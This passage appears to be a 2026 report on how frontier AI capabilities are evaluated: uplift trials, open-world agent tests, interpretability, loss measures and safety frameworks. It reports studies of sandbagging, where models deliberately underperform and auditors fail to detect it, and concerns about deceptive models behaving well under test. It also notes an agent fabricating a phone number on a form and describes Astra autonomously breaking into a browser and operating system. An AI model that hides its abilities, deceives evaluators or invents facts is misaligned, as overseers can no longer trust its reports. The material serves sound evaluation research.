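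Counting only completed tasks also hid some progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead at 21. In an analysis they hadn't planned before the trial, they pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models multiply success at a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The model may therefore have provided a modest benefit, or even a doubling. The result is good evidence against a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect that should worry evaluators.

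Participants' accounts suggest why the models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and novices may not have known enough to notice. About 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so poor use of the models can't easily explain the whole result.

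### The same generation of models on written tests

Models from the same period did very well on tests that required no laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models and tested them on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. On the virology questions, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, while experts without models scored 22%. On questions about human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10% to 41%, and the experts scored 31%.

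In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making them roughly three and a half times as likely to answer correctly. The paper summarises this uplift as 4.16 times greater accuracy (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of accuracies.

The uplift disappeared on a long virology design task, where novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the main scientific paper on the method, and they suspect this removed much of the models' advantage. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from help finding the right information. But an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable.

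On a set of molecular biology questions, the novices with models also scored lower than a model working alone, at 25% compared with 49%. Testing the model by itself would have overestimated what these users could achieve, even before they had to do any physical work. But a person's help can also raise the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone.

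The two studies differ in too many ways to calculate exactly how much smaller the uplift is in the laboratory than at the computer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people without science backgrounds answered all the written questions, and none of the participants had to keep cells alive for weeks. Still, the contrast fits other evidence. CSIS cites a study in which using a model made non-experts' odds of writing a feasible plan for producing a virus 4.7 times as high, but the participants didn't have to follow the plan. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

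### What the laboratory result leaves open

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only in the last weeks of the trial. They caution against treating their result as the worst that frontier models could do. A newer model might give the right DNA sequences, which would remove one of the problems that held novices back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites evidence that more recent models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. But the 2025 models also seemed to give expert advice, and it made little measurable difference to who finished the work. Researchers would have to repeat the laboratory trial with newer models to find out whether better advice changes that.

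Such trials would need to be repeated often. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's co-authors, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The article recommends a new trial about every six months. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing several models together would be much cheaper than testing each one separately.

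Between trials, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a new model's score on one benchmark, and researchers would estimate the weights β from earlier trials. This would be quick and cheap, but there are still too few comparable trials to estimate many weights reliably. The prediction has also proved hard for biology experts and skilled forecasters, who expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups' success and got the direction of the difference wrong.

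Even a precise measure of uplift wouldn't directly give the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. One likely reason is that a novice who learns to make a virus must still want to use it, obtain the materials and avoid detection.

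Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift for experts comes first and matters more for the worst risks. Experts already have the manual skills the novices lacked, and they are more likely to notice when a model is wrong. This is a good reason not to treat the laboratory result as generally reassuring, but a trial with experts would be much harder to run. METR points out that researchers would have to recruit teams of experts and decide what counts as success in work nobody has done before.

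The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But the participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study the techniques at home or ask anyone for advice, whereas a determined attacker would face fewer restrictions.

### An agent that published an iPhone app

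An uplift trial includes a human user, but researchers still control the setting. Kapoor and colleagues recommend also testing agents in the real world. In what they call an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts one or a few long, messy tasks, often using real services and dealing with real people. The evaluators may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, and they judge the result mainly by reading the logs. Kapoor and colleagues don't require all of these features. For example, they count a long-running project in which Claude plays Pokémon, although it takes place inside a game.

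In their first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to publish an iPhone app. They chose a simple app because they wanted to test how the agent handled certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the review process more than how well it programmed. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. Humans intervened five times, and only one intervention, over missing login details, was avoidable.

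The run cost about $1,000, of which development and submission took only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without prompting, it found a cheaper way to check, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Someone who wanted to flood the App Store with such apps could probably make each one for far less than $1,000. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published their results.

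The logs also revealed problems that a pass result alone would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and one of its promotional screenshots has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so even acceptance by a real organisation can be a poor measure of quality.

#### Why benchmarks can err in both directions

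Kapoor and colleagues argue that, apart from the overlap between tests and training, benchmarks overstate ability because they leave out much of the confusion of real work, such as unclear instructions and changing conditions. Developers may also improve a score in ways that make a model less useful. For example, a model that always guesses will score higher on multiple-choice medical questions than one that admits when it doesn't know, but the second model would be more useful to a doctor.

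Benchmarks can also understate ability. Evaluators with hundreds of tasks can't step in whenever an obstacle, such as a limit on web requests, stops the agent, and they can't spend much on each attempt. By contrast, Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one project in which Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run.

Open-world evaluations have almost the opposite weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues concede that other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, and that differences between runs may be larger than differences between models. When people help the agent, it is harder to tell how much it did by itself. Judging the result takes expertise, and reviewers may miss important events in a log of hundreds of millions of tokens. The internet also changes, so an agent that repeats the task a year later may find a published account of how to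 do it.

These evaluations are therefore best at showing that something is possible. To test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators would still have to use proxy tasks, such as opening accounts and dealing with unfamiliar organisations.

### Code that passed its tests but not its review

In programming, researchers can compare test results with real-world judgements on a larger scale. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether open-source maintainers would accept code that passes SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's automated tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

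Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. The corrected approval rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the automated pass rates. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

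Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

Automated tests can also be too strict, because programmers often write them to check one particular solution, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains. This seemed to be rare in METR's study, where maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 bugs and found only one bug for which the tests had rejected a valid fix. The sample is small, but it suggests these tests made the models look more useful than they were.

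Evaluators should not apply the same discount to a hacking test. The right correction depends on what the user wants to do, and METR measured this one for people who maintain software. Maintainers care about style because they will have to work with the code for years, but an attacker may need an exploit to work only once. An evaluator should therefore discount exploits that fail outside the test, but not those that are only badly written.

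METR had also found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers in early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. In the notation of Vaccaro and colleagues, U was below 1 for these developers. A model can have a high success rate alone and still hinder someone already good at the job.

### Whether a score needs its context

Some critics went further in 2026 and argued that judging capability by scores is a category error. They say better benchmarks won't solve the problem, because any score leaves out the conditions and causes that explain what it means for safety. They cite the break-in at Hugging Face. If the models had used stolen answers to get a perfect score, nobody could have learned from the score that the break-in had happened or that OpenAI had switched off the cyber safeguards. The critics want evaluators to study how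 and why a model succeeds, and to interview users as part of uplift trials.

The break-in is a strong example, because the behaviour outside the set task was much more alarming than success at the task would have been. But studies with more context have serious drawbacks. The laboratory trial took too long to inform the release of the models it tested, and the app experiment was a single run that can't show which model is best. Each study also describes only its own context. A government can't work out what a trained biologist could do with a newer model from how undergraduates did in a well-stocked laboratory in 2025. Benchmarks are quick enough to run on every release, and they let evaluators compare models under the same conditions.

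Scores have also been useful in some cases, which critics overlook when they call them a category error. METR notes that while models did worse than experts on biology questions, companies could use those results to help rule out danger. Once models overtook the experts, the results could no longer do this, because a high score on written questions might or might not mean that a model would help a novice do more in a laboratory. In cybersecurity, a high score needs less additional evidence to indicate danger, because a test can include most of the steps of a real attack. The critics' argument is therefore strongest where people must still take several steps to get from a model's answer to the harm.

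METR proposes continuing to run benchmarks on every new model and using regular trials to check what the scores mean in practice. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the company could strengthen its safeguards. This works only if the company still controls the model. Once it has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a trial that ends six months later would come too late.

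## Evidence from inside the model and from its training

Benchmarks and uplift trials measure what a model does, or what people do with it. A developer also has the model's weights, training data and training record. These might show how the invented company's model passed four exercises every time, or whether it could have passed the thirty it failed. But such evidence matters for safety only if it changes the conclusion evaluators would have drawn from behavioural tests alone.

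### Testing what the developer understands

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed testing how well a developer understands what kind of model its training produced and why. Developers would still use behavioural tests to measure capability, and would have to show more understanding as their models became more capable.

Hubinger's main concern was alignment, whether a model has the goals its developer intended, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. Hubinger wrote in a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), that behavioural tests would probably be fine for capabilities, partly because it would be hard for a model to keep underperforming while its developer fine-tuned it on the task it was pretending to fail. The proposal is therefore a weaker argument for looking inside a model to measure its capabilities than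 it may seem.

Hubinger also admitted that nobody knew how a developer could prove that it understood its model. One candidate was causal scrubbing, in which researchers state which parts of a model produce some behaviour, scramble everything else, and check that the behaviour survives. But anyone could pass by claiming that the whole model matters, since there would be nothing left to scramble. Another option was to have developers predict how their model would respond to new inputs. A developer that predicts well on ordinary inputs may still predict badly on the rare ones that matter, and testers may be unable to produce those. If the inputs come from a narrow set, the rate of correct predictions has much the same weakness as a task-success rate.

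### Looking for a plan inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent and how those numbers produce its output. They usually look for internal activity that accompanies a particular idea, then alter that activity to see whether the output changes as expected.

Examining a model's internal activity can sometimes show whether it chose a later step before an earlier one, which a test on a practice network can't. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Chess programs normally search through possible continuations, but this network can pick a strong move from the position alone. The researchers chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, then interfered with the internal activity for one square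 at a time. Leela was especially likely to miss the right first move when they disturbed the square where its second move would land. A probe, which is a small program trained to read Leela's internal activity, identified that second move 92% of the time.

The puzzles had clear best lines of play, so the result doesn't show that Leela looks ahead in every position. Diogo Cruz (2025) later found signs that the same network looks ahead up to seven moves, counting both players' moves, but the depth varied greatly with the position.

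Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a short plan in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line leading up to "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

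Their method has serious limits. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they were studying a simplified copy of the model's computation. Also, not all models plan their rhymes. Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of plan in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, and found that it improvised on the same poem task. When it wrote short programs, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar problems.

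Planning a rhyme also means looking only a few words ahead, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra spent hours on Zero Energy. In that time an agent can keep its plan in written reasoning, notes and files, so a study of how it chooses the next word would miss most of the planning. Even if researchers found no look-ahead inside Astra, it would still have broken into the network. That finding might help predict where the model would fail next, but it would be a poor reason to lower the danger rating.

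So far, the internal evidence on planning has mostly explained successes that people had already seen. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. They found an internal map of where the agent would walk and push each box. When they altered the map, the agent often followed the altered plan, which is good evidence of planning. But DeepMind researchers had already suspected in 2019 that this kind of agent planned, because it solved more levels when given extra time to compute before moving.

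Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 does not match its internal computation. When asked, the model describes carrying the one, as taught in school. Internally, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. An evaluator who relied on the model's explanation would have been wrong about its method, but the answer, 95, was correct, so the finding would not have changed the model's score for addition.

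Harding and Sharadin would allow evaluators to include such evidence in the pass condition. A model might have to represent some property of the input, as well as give the right answer. In a cyber test, evaluators could require an internal representation of the flaw before giving the model credit for an exploit. This would help exclude lucky passes, but a model that used an unfamiliar representation would fail the test even if it could attack a hospital.

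### Ability that a model hides

Examining a model's internals has come closer to changing a capability verdict in cases of sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2024) told models to do badly on multiple-choice tests and then added random noise to their weights. Such noise normally lowers a model's score, but it often raised the scores of the sandbagging models, apparently because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the underlying ability. An evaluator who saw only the original scores would have underestimated these models.

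A harder test gave less encouraging results. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues, many of them at AISI, had one team train five models, some of which hid their abilities. A second team couldn't reliably identify which ones did. Behavioural checks failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the models' internal activity had looked more promising beforehand, but they weren't reliable either.

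Further training on correct examples of the task recovered the hidden performance more consistently, which fits Hubinger's expectation. But it also improved some honest models, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could become may not care whether it had been. The bigger problem is that correct examples may not exist for an attack nobody has carried out.

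Both studies used models deliberately made to underperform, so they don't show that internal methods have exposed a hidden dangerous capability in a commercial model. Researchers also relied on behaviour to check what they found inside models. Tice and colleagues knew the noise had worked because the score went up. Jenner and colleagues compared their probe's answers with Leela's best line of play, and Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the "rabbit" plan by reading the line the altered model wrote. Without checks like these, a researcher can find a pattern inside a model that has no effect on what the model does.

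### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Examining a model's training data could help evaluators tell whether it passed a task by recalling a solution it had read. They usually check for this by writing new tasks. Chen and colleagues' review of what machine understanding might require includes a possible condition that a system must have acquired its ability in the right way. Safety evaluators have a narrower interest in how a model came to pass a task, which is whether it recalled the solution from training.

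In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish recalling an answer from applying a general method. Retraining a model without each document to measure that document's effect would take far too much computation, so they estimated the effect with influence functions. A document gets a high score if training on it would move the model's weights in a direction that makes a particular answer more likely.

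Researchers scored 5 million training documents for their influence on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The models answered 40 factual questions and 40 that needed simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line. The researchers then searched the most influential documents for the answers.

| | Factual questions with the answer in a top document | Reasoning questions with the answer in a top document |
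|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 55% | About 7% |
| Larger model | 30% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, the same documents tended to be influential across different problems of the same type. Many demonstrated a procedure, for instance with a formula or code. The models therefore seem to have learned a method from many examples rather than stored each answer. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and the mathematics was easy, so the result may not hold for exploit writing.

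Later studies have searched much more data. Tyler Chang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 160 billion tokens of training text for the passages that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. They found that these passages often didn't state the fact in the answer, and that an ordinary text search was better at finding passages that did. So the presence of a published exploit in the training data doesn't prove that the model used it. OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds exact matches between a model's output and trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. It needs access to the training data, which most leading developers keep private, and it misses paraphrases.

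Tracing a pass to training data can change how an evaluator explains it, but has less often changed the verdict about danger. OpenAI has Astra's training data, yet the main check it published on the perfect ExploitBench score was the fresh set of flaws. That was a sensible choice, because searching old documents couldn't have measured what Astra could do with new flaws. Tracing would add more after a single striking success, such as the discovery of an apparently unknown flaw. Nobody can write a matched second task for that, but a search might find an obscure bug report in the training data.

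### Measuring ability without tasks

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' progress that involves no tasks, attempts or pass conditions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should share such a measure and use it to inform safety standards.

The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. To compute the loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, researchers take text the model hasn't seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

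L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, its average loss on them would be (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3, or 1.03. Better predictions give a lower loss. Loss still measures the model's behavior, but computing it doesn't require anyone to define success or find the prompt that produces the model's best performance.

OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on an earlier OpenAI discussion, quotes staff explaining that the company uses this code because it knows the code "is not out there", so a model is unlikely to have memorised it. The table's figures come from the announcement, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss L into e^(−L), the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct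 next token.

| | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

#### The break in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

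The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

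The break may also be a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once. That would explain a sudden drop without implying that the new pace will last. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

Indices that combine many benchmark results show no matching break in trend. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, a skill that improves benchmark scores but isn't measured by loss. If so, the loss record may show an acceleration in one component of ability that wasn't visible in the task scores. That possibility is a reason to test new models sooner and more thoroughly, but it doesn't change the assessment of any particular model.

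#### Why a loss figure doesn't identify a danger

For several years, a regulator who watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on this stage at all.

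A large change in one skill can also barely affect an average over millions of tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 in OpenAI's test code depends on noticing an exploitable flaw, and a new model doubles the probability it gives each of those tokens. The loss falls by (ln 2)/10,000, or about 0.00007. Even on the slow trend before 2026, the loss fell by that much in little more than a day. The test text is also all code, so the loss on it is at best indirect evidence about skill in virology.

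Better prediction doesn't guarantee a better score on a given test either. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace part of the difficulty of forecasting scores to the probabilities that models give wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 40% and no other option more than 25%, so it gets the question right. A later model gives the right option 45% but one wrong option 50%, so it gets the question wrong despite giving the right option a higher probability than the first model did. To forecast the score, researchers would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes.

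Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, so their loss per token is lower for the same quality of prediction. If a passage has a total loss of 100, a model that splits it into 100 tokens scores 1.00, and one that splits it into 130 scores 0.77. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, as long as every company used the same text.

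Pachocki doesn't claim that the loss can identify a danger. He expects abilities to appear between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". A loss of 0.76 means something to a mathematician only because people saw what that model could prove. Someone will have to test the next model on hacking and biology tasks to find out what a loss of 0.70 means in those fields.

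## How frontier safety frameworks turn results into decisions

A developer still has to decide what test scores, trial results and training records mean for a model's release. Most leading developers explain how they will make that decision in a frontier safety framework, a written policy that describes which abilities would call for stronger safeguards and who judges whether a model has them. The invented company had a very simple rule of this kind, which was to release its model with ordinary safeguards if it scored below 20% on forty exercises.

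Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds by describing an ability in words. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its High threshold for biology as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. No task score is equivalent to that description, so someone has to decide which scores would be evidence that a model has that ability.

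### Ruling a capability in or out

Evaluators rule out a capability by showing that a model lacks it, and rule it in by showing that the model has it. Much evidence does neither. For example, the invented company's result was compatible with a true success rate above or below the company's threshold.

A framework therefore needs a rule for uncertain cases. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and adopt the next level of safeguards. That rule would have required the invented company to strengthen its safeguards, even though its model's average score was below the threshold.

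Such a rule makes sense because adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary can cost far less than releasing a dangerous model without them. Suppose better safeguards would cost $10 million and would prevent all the damage from releasing a dangerous model, which would otherwise average $10 billion. The safeguards are then worth their cost whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.1% ($10 million divided by $10 billion). Precautions such as halting development can cost far more, so a company may reasonably want stronger evidence before taking them.

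A developer can take precautions without having found that a model is dangerous. Anthropic expected that it might be unable for a long time to rule out a risk in models that had not been shown to be close to the threshold.

### Anthropic's 2025 thresholds

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. It also called for testing every three months and a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the dangerous level. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

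Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in March 2025, had two thresholds for weapons and two for AI research. A model would cross the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would assume these people had funding and up to a year, and compare what they could do using the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. It admitted that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

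The lower research threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the higher threshold if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years, or roughly 1,000-fold (35²).

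The 2025 policy tied these thresholds to only one kind of task, software work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of these tasks. A model that could do them would not automatically cross either threshold, but the company would start testing for the full research abilities. The policy did not set a pass rate or list the tasks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) kept the same check.

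Even in 2025, Anthropic could not rely on low scores alone. It also had to test versions of the model without safety training, forecast how much scores might improve before the next round of tests, and argue that it had considered the most likely and serious threats.

#### When the check stopped working

Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was near the middle of the two-to-eight-hour range, so a test built from tasks of that length could no longer easily rule out a capability. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling out this ability was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

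METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an external review of Anthropic's case, explains that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the autonomy tests, scoring too high for them to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied on other evidence, including a survey of employees who used the model. One question was whether Opus 4.6 had less than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for a junior colleague within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR found that one respondent had never directly answered this question, and it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

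The survey could cover planning, judgement and other parts of research that short tasks leave out. But the respondents worked for the company whose model they were judging, and an outsider couldn't repeat the survey. METR's correction shows that a reviewer with enough access can still check such evidence, at least in part.

### Version 3.4 and the doubled rate of progress

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the company says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

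A task score would be hard to use for the threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model would cross that threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Evaluators can test the model on parts of a specialist's work, but they also have to judge whether being unable to do those parts is what currently stops such teams.

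A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research in two ways. The first is that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

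Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If capability normally grows 9-fold a year by some measure, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Growth of 30-fold would be only about one and a half years of normal progress (ln 30 / ln 9 = 1.55). Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce results twice as fast.

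Under the July revision, AI tools can double the rate of progress without crossing the threshold if the overall pace is unchanged. Suppose progress has always been 9-fold a year, but other sources of progress have slowed, so that without AI tools it would now be only 3-fold. The tools have doubled the rate, because 9-fold progress would otherwise take two years. Anthropic's reason for not counting this is that the trend might simply continue. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing it.

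Whether a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold can depend on what it thinks caused the model's gains. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a digest of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, the model beat the best human results on every task in Anthropic's automated research tests, and its capabilities were above the previous trend. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it attributed the gain to human research and thought the model couldn't yet replace its researchers, especially senior ones. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Outsiders would need internal records to check whether human research caused the gain.

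OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define thresholds for AI research partly by results.

| | Speed of AI progress | Replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the normal rate | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost |
| OpenAI (Critical) | One generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A superhuman research agent |
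| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates | Any Google team working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost |

It would be hard for a model to cross a speed threshold through memorised answers. But OpenAI calls its own speed measure a lagging indicator, because a company that has seen several months of faster progress has already been using the model for months. Whether progress appears to have doubled could also depend on how the company measures it. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in 2026, while indices that combine many benchmarks showed no matching change.

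Crossing a threshold also has fewer automatic consequences than it used to. In 2025 Anthropic promised to restrict a model until it had the required safeguards. It now sets out recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them alone, because a company that paused might only let less careful competitors take the lead. It does promise to delay development if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead but can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

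### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. The second is that it can invent and carry out a complete new strategy for attacking well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI gives no score for either condition.

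#### From "cannot rule out" to designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Without waiting to confirm the capability, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, began to isolate its test environments, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

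OpenAI had already retired the capture-the-flag exercises and another benchmark it had used to assess the lower High level, because models had saturated them. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was suspect, so OpenAI then wrote a test with newer flaws. It also used SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. The programs were private, which made memorised answers unlikely. Given four attempts at each of 262 challenges, Astra solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

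These results showed that Astra was much stronger than Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, but not that Astra could break into many well-protected systems by itself. SRE-Bench measures one skill that an attacker might need, and a model could be excellent at it without being able to find a new flaw in a modern browser.

OpenAI's experts tested that ability more directly, on a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or influence its research direction, because the first Critical condition excludes human help. Astra broke into the browser and found several previously unknown flaws in the hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, it had used one of those flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of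 the machine.

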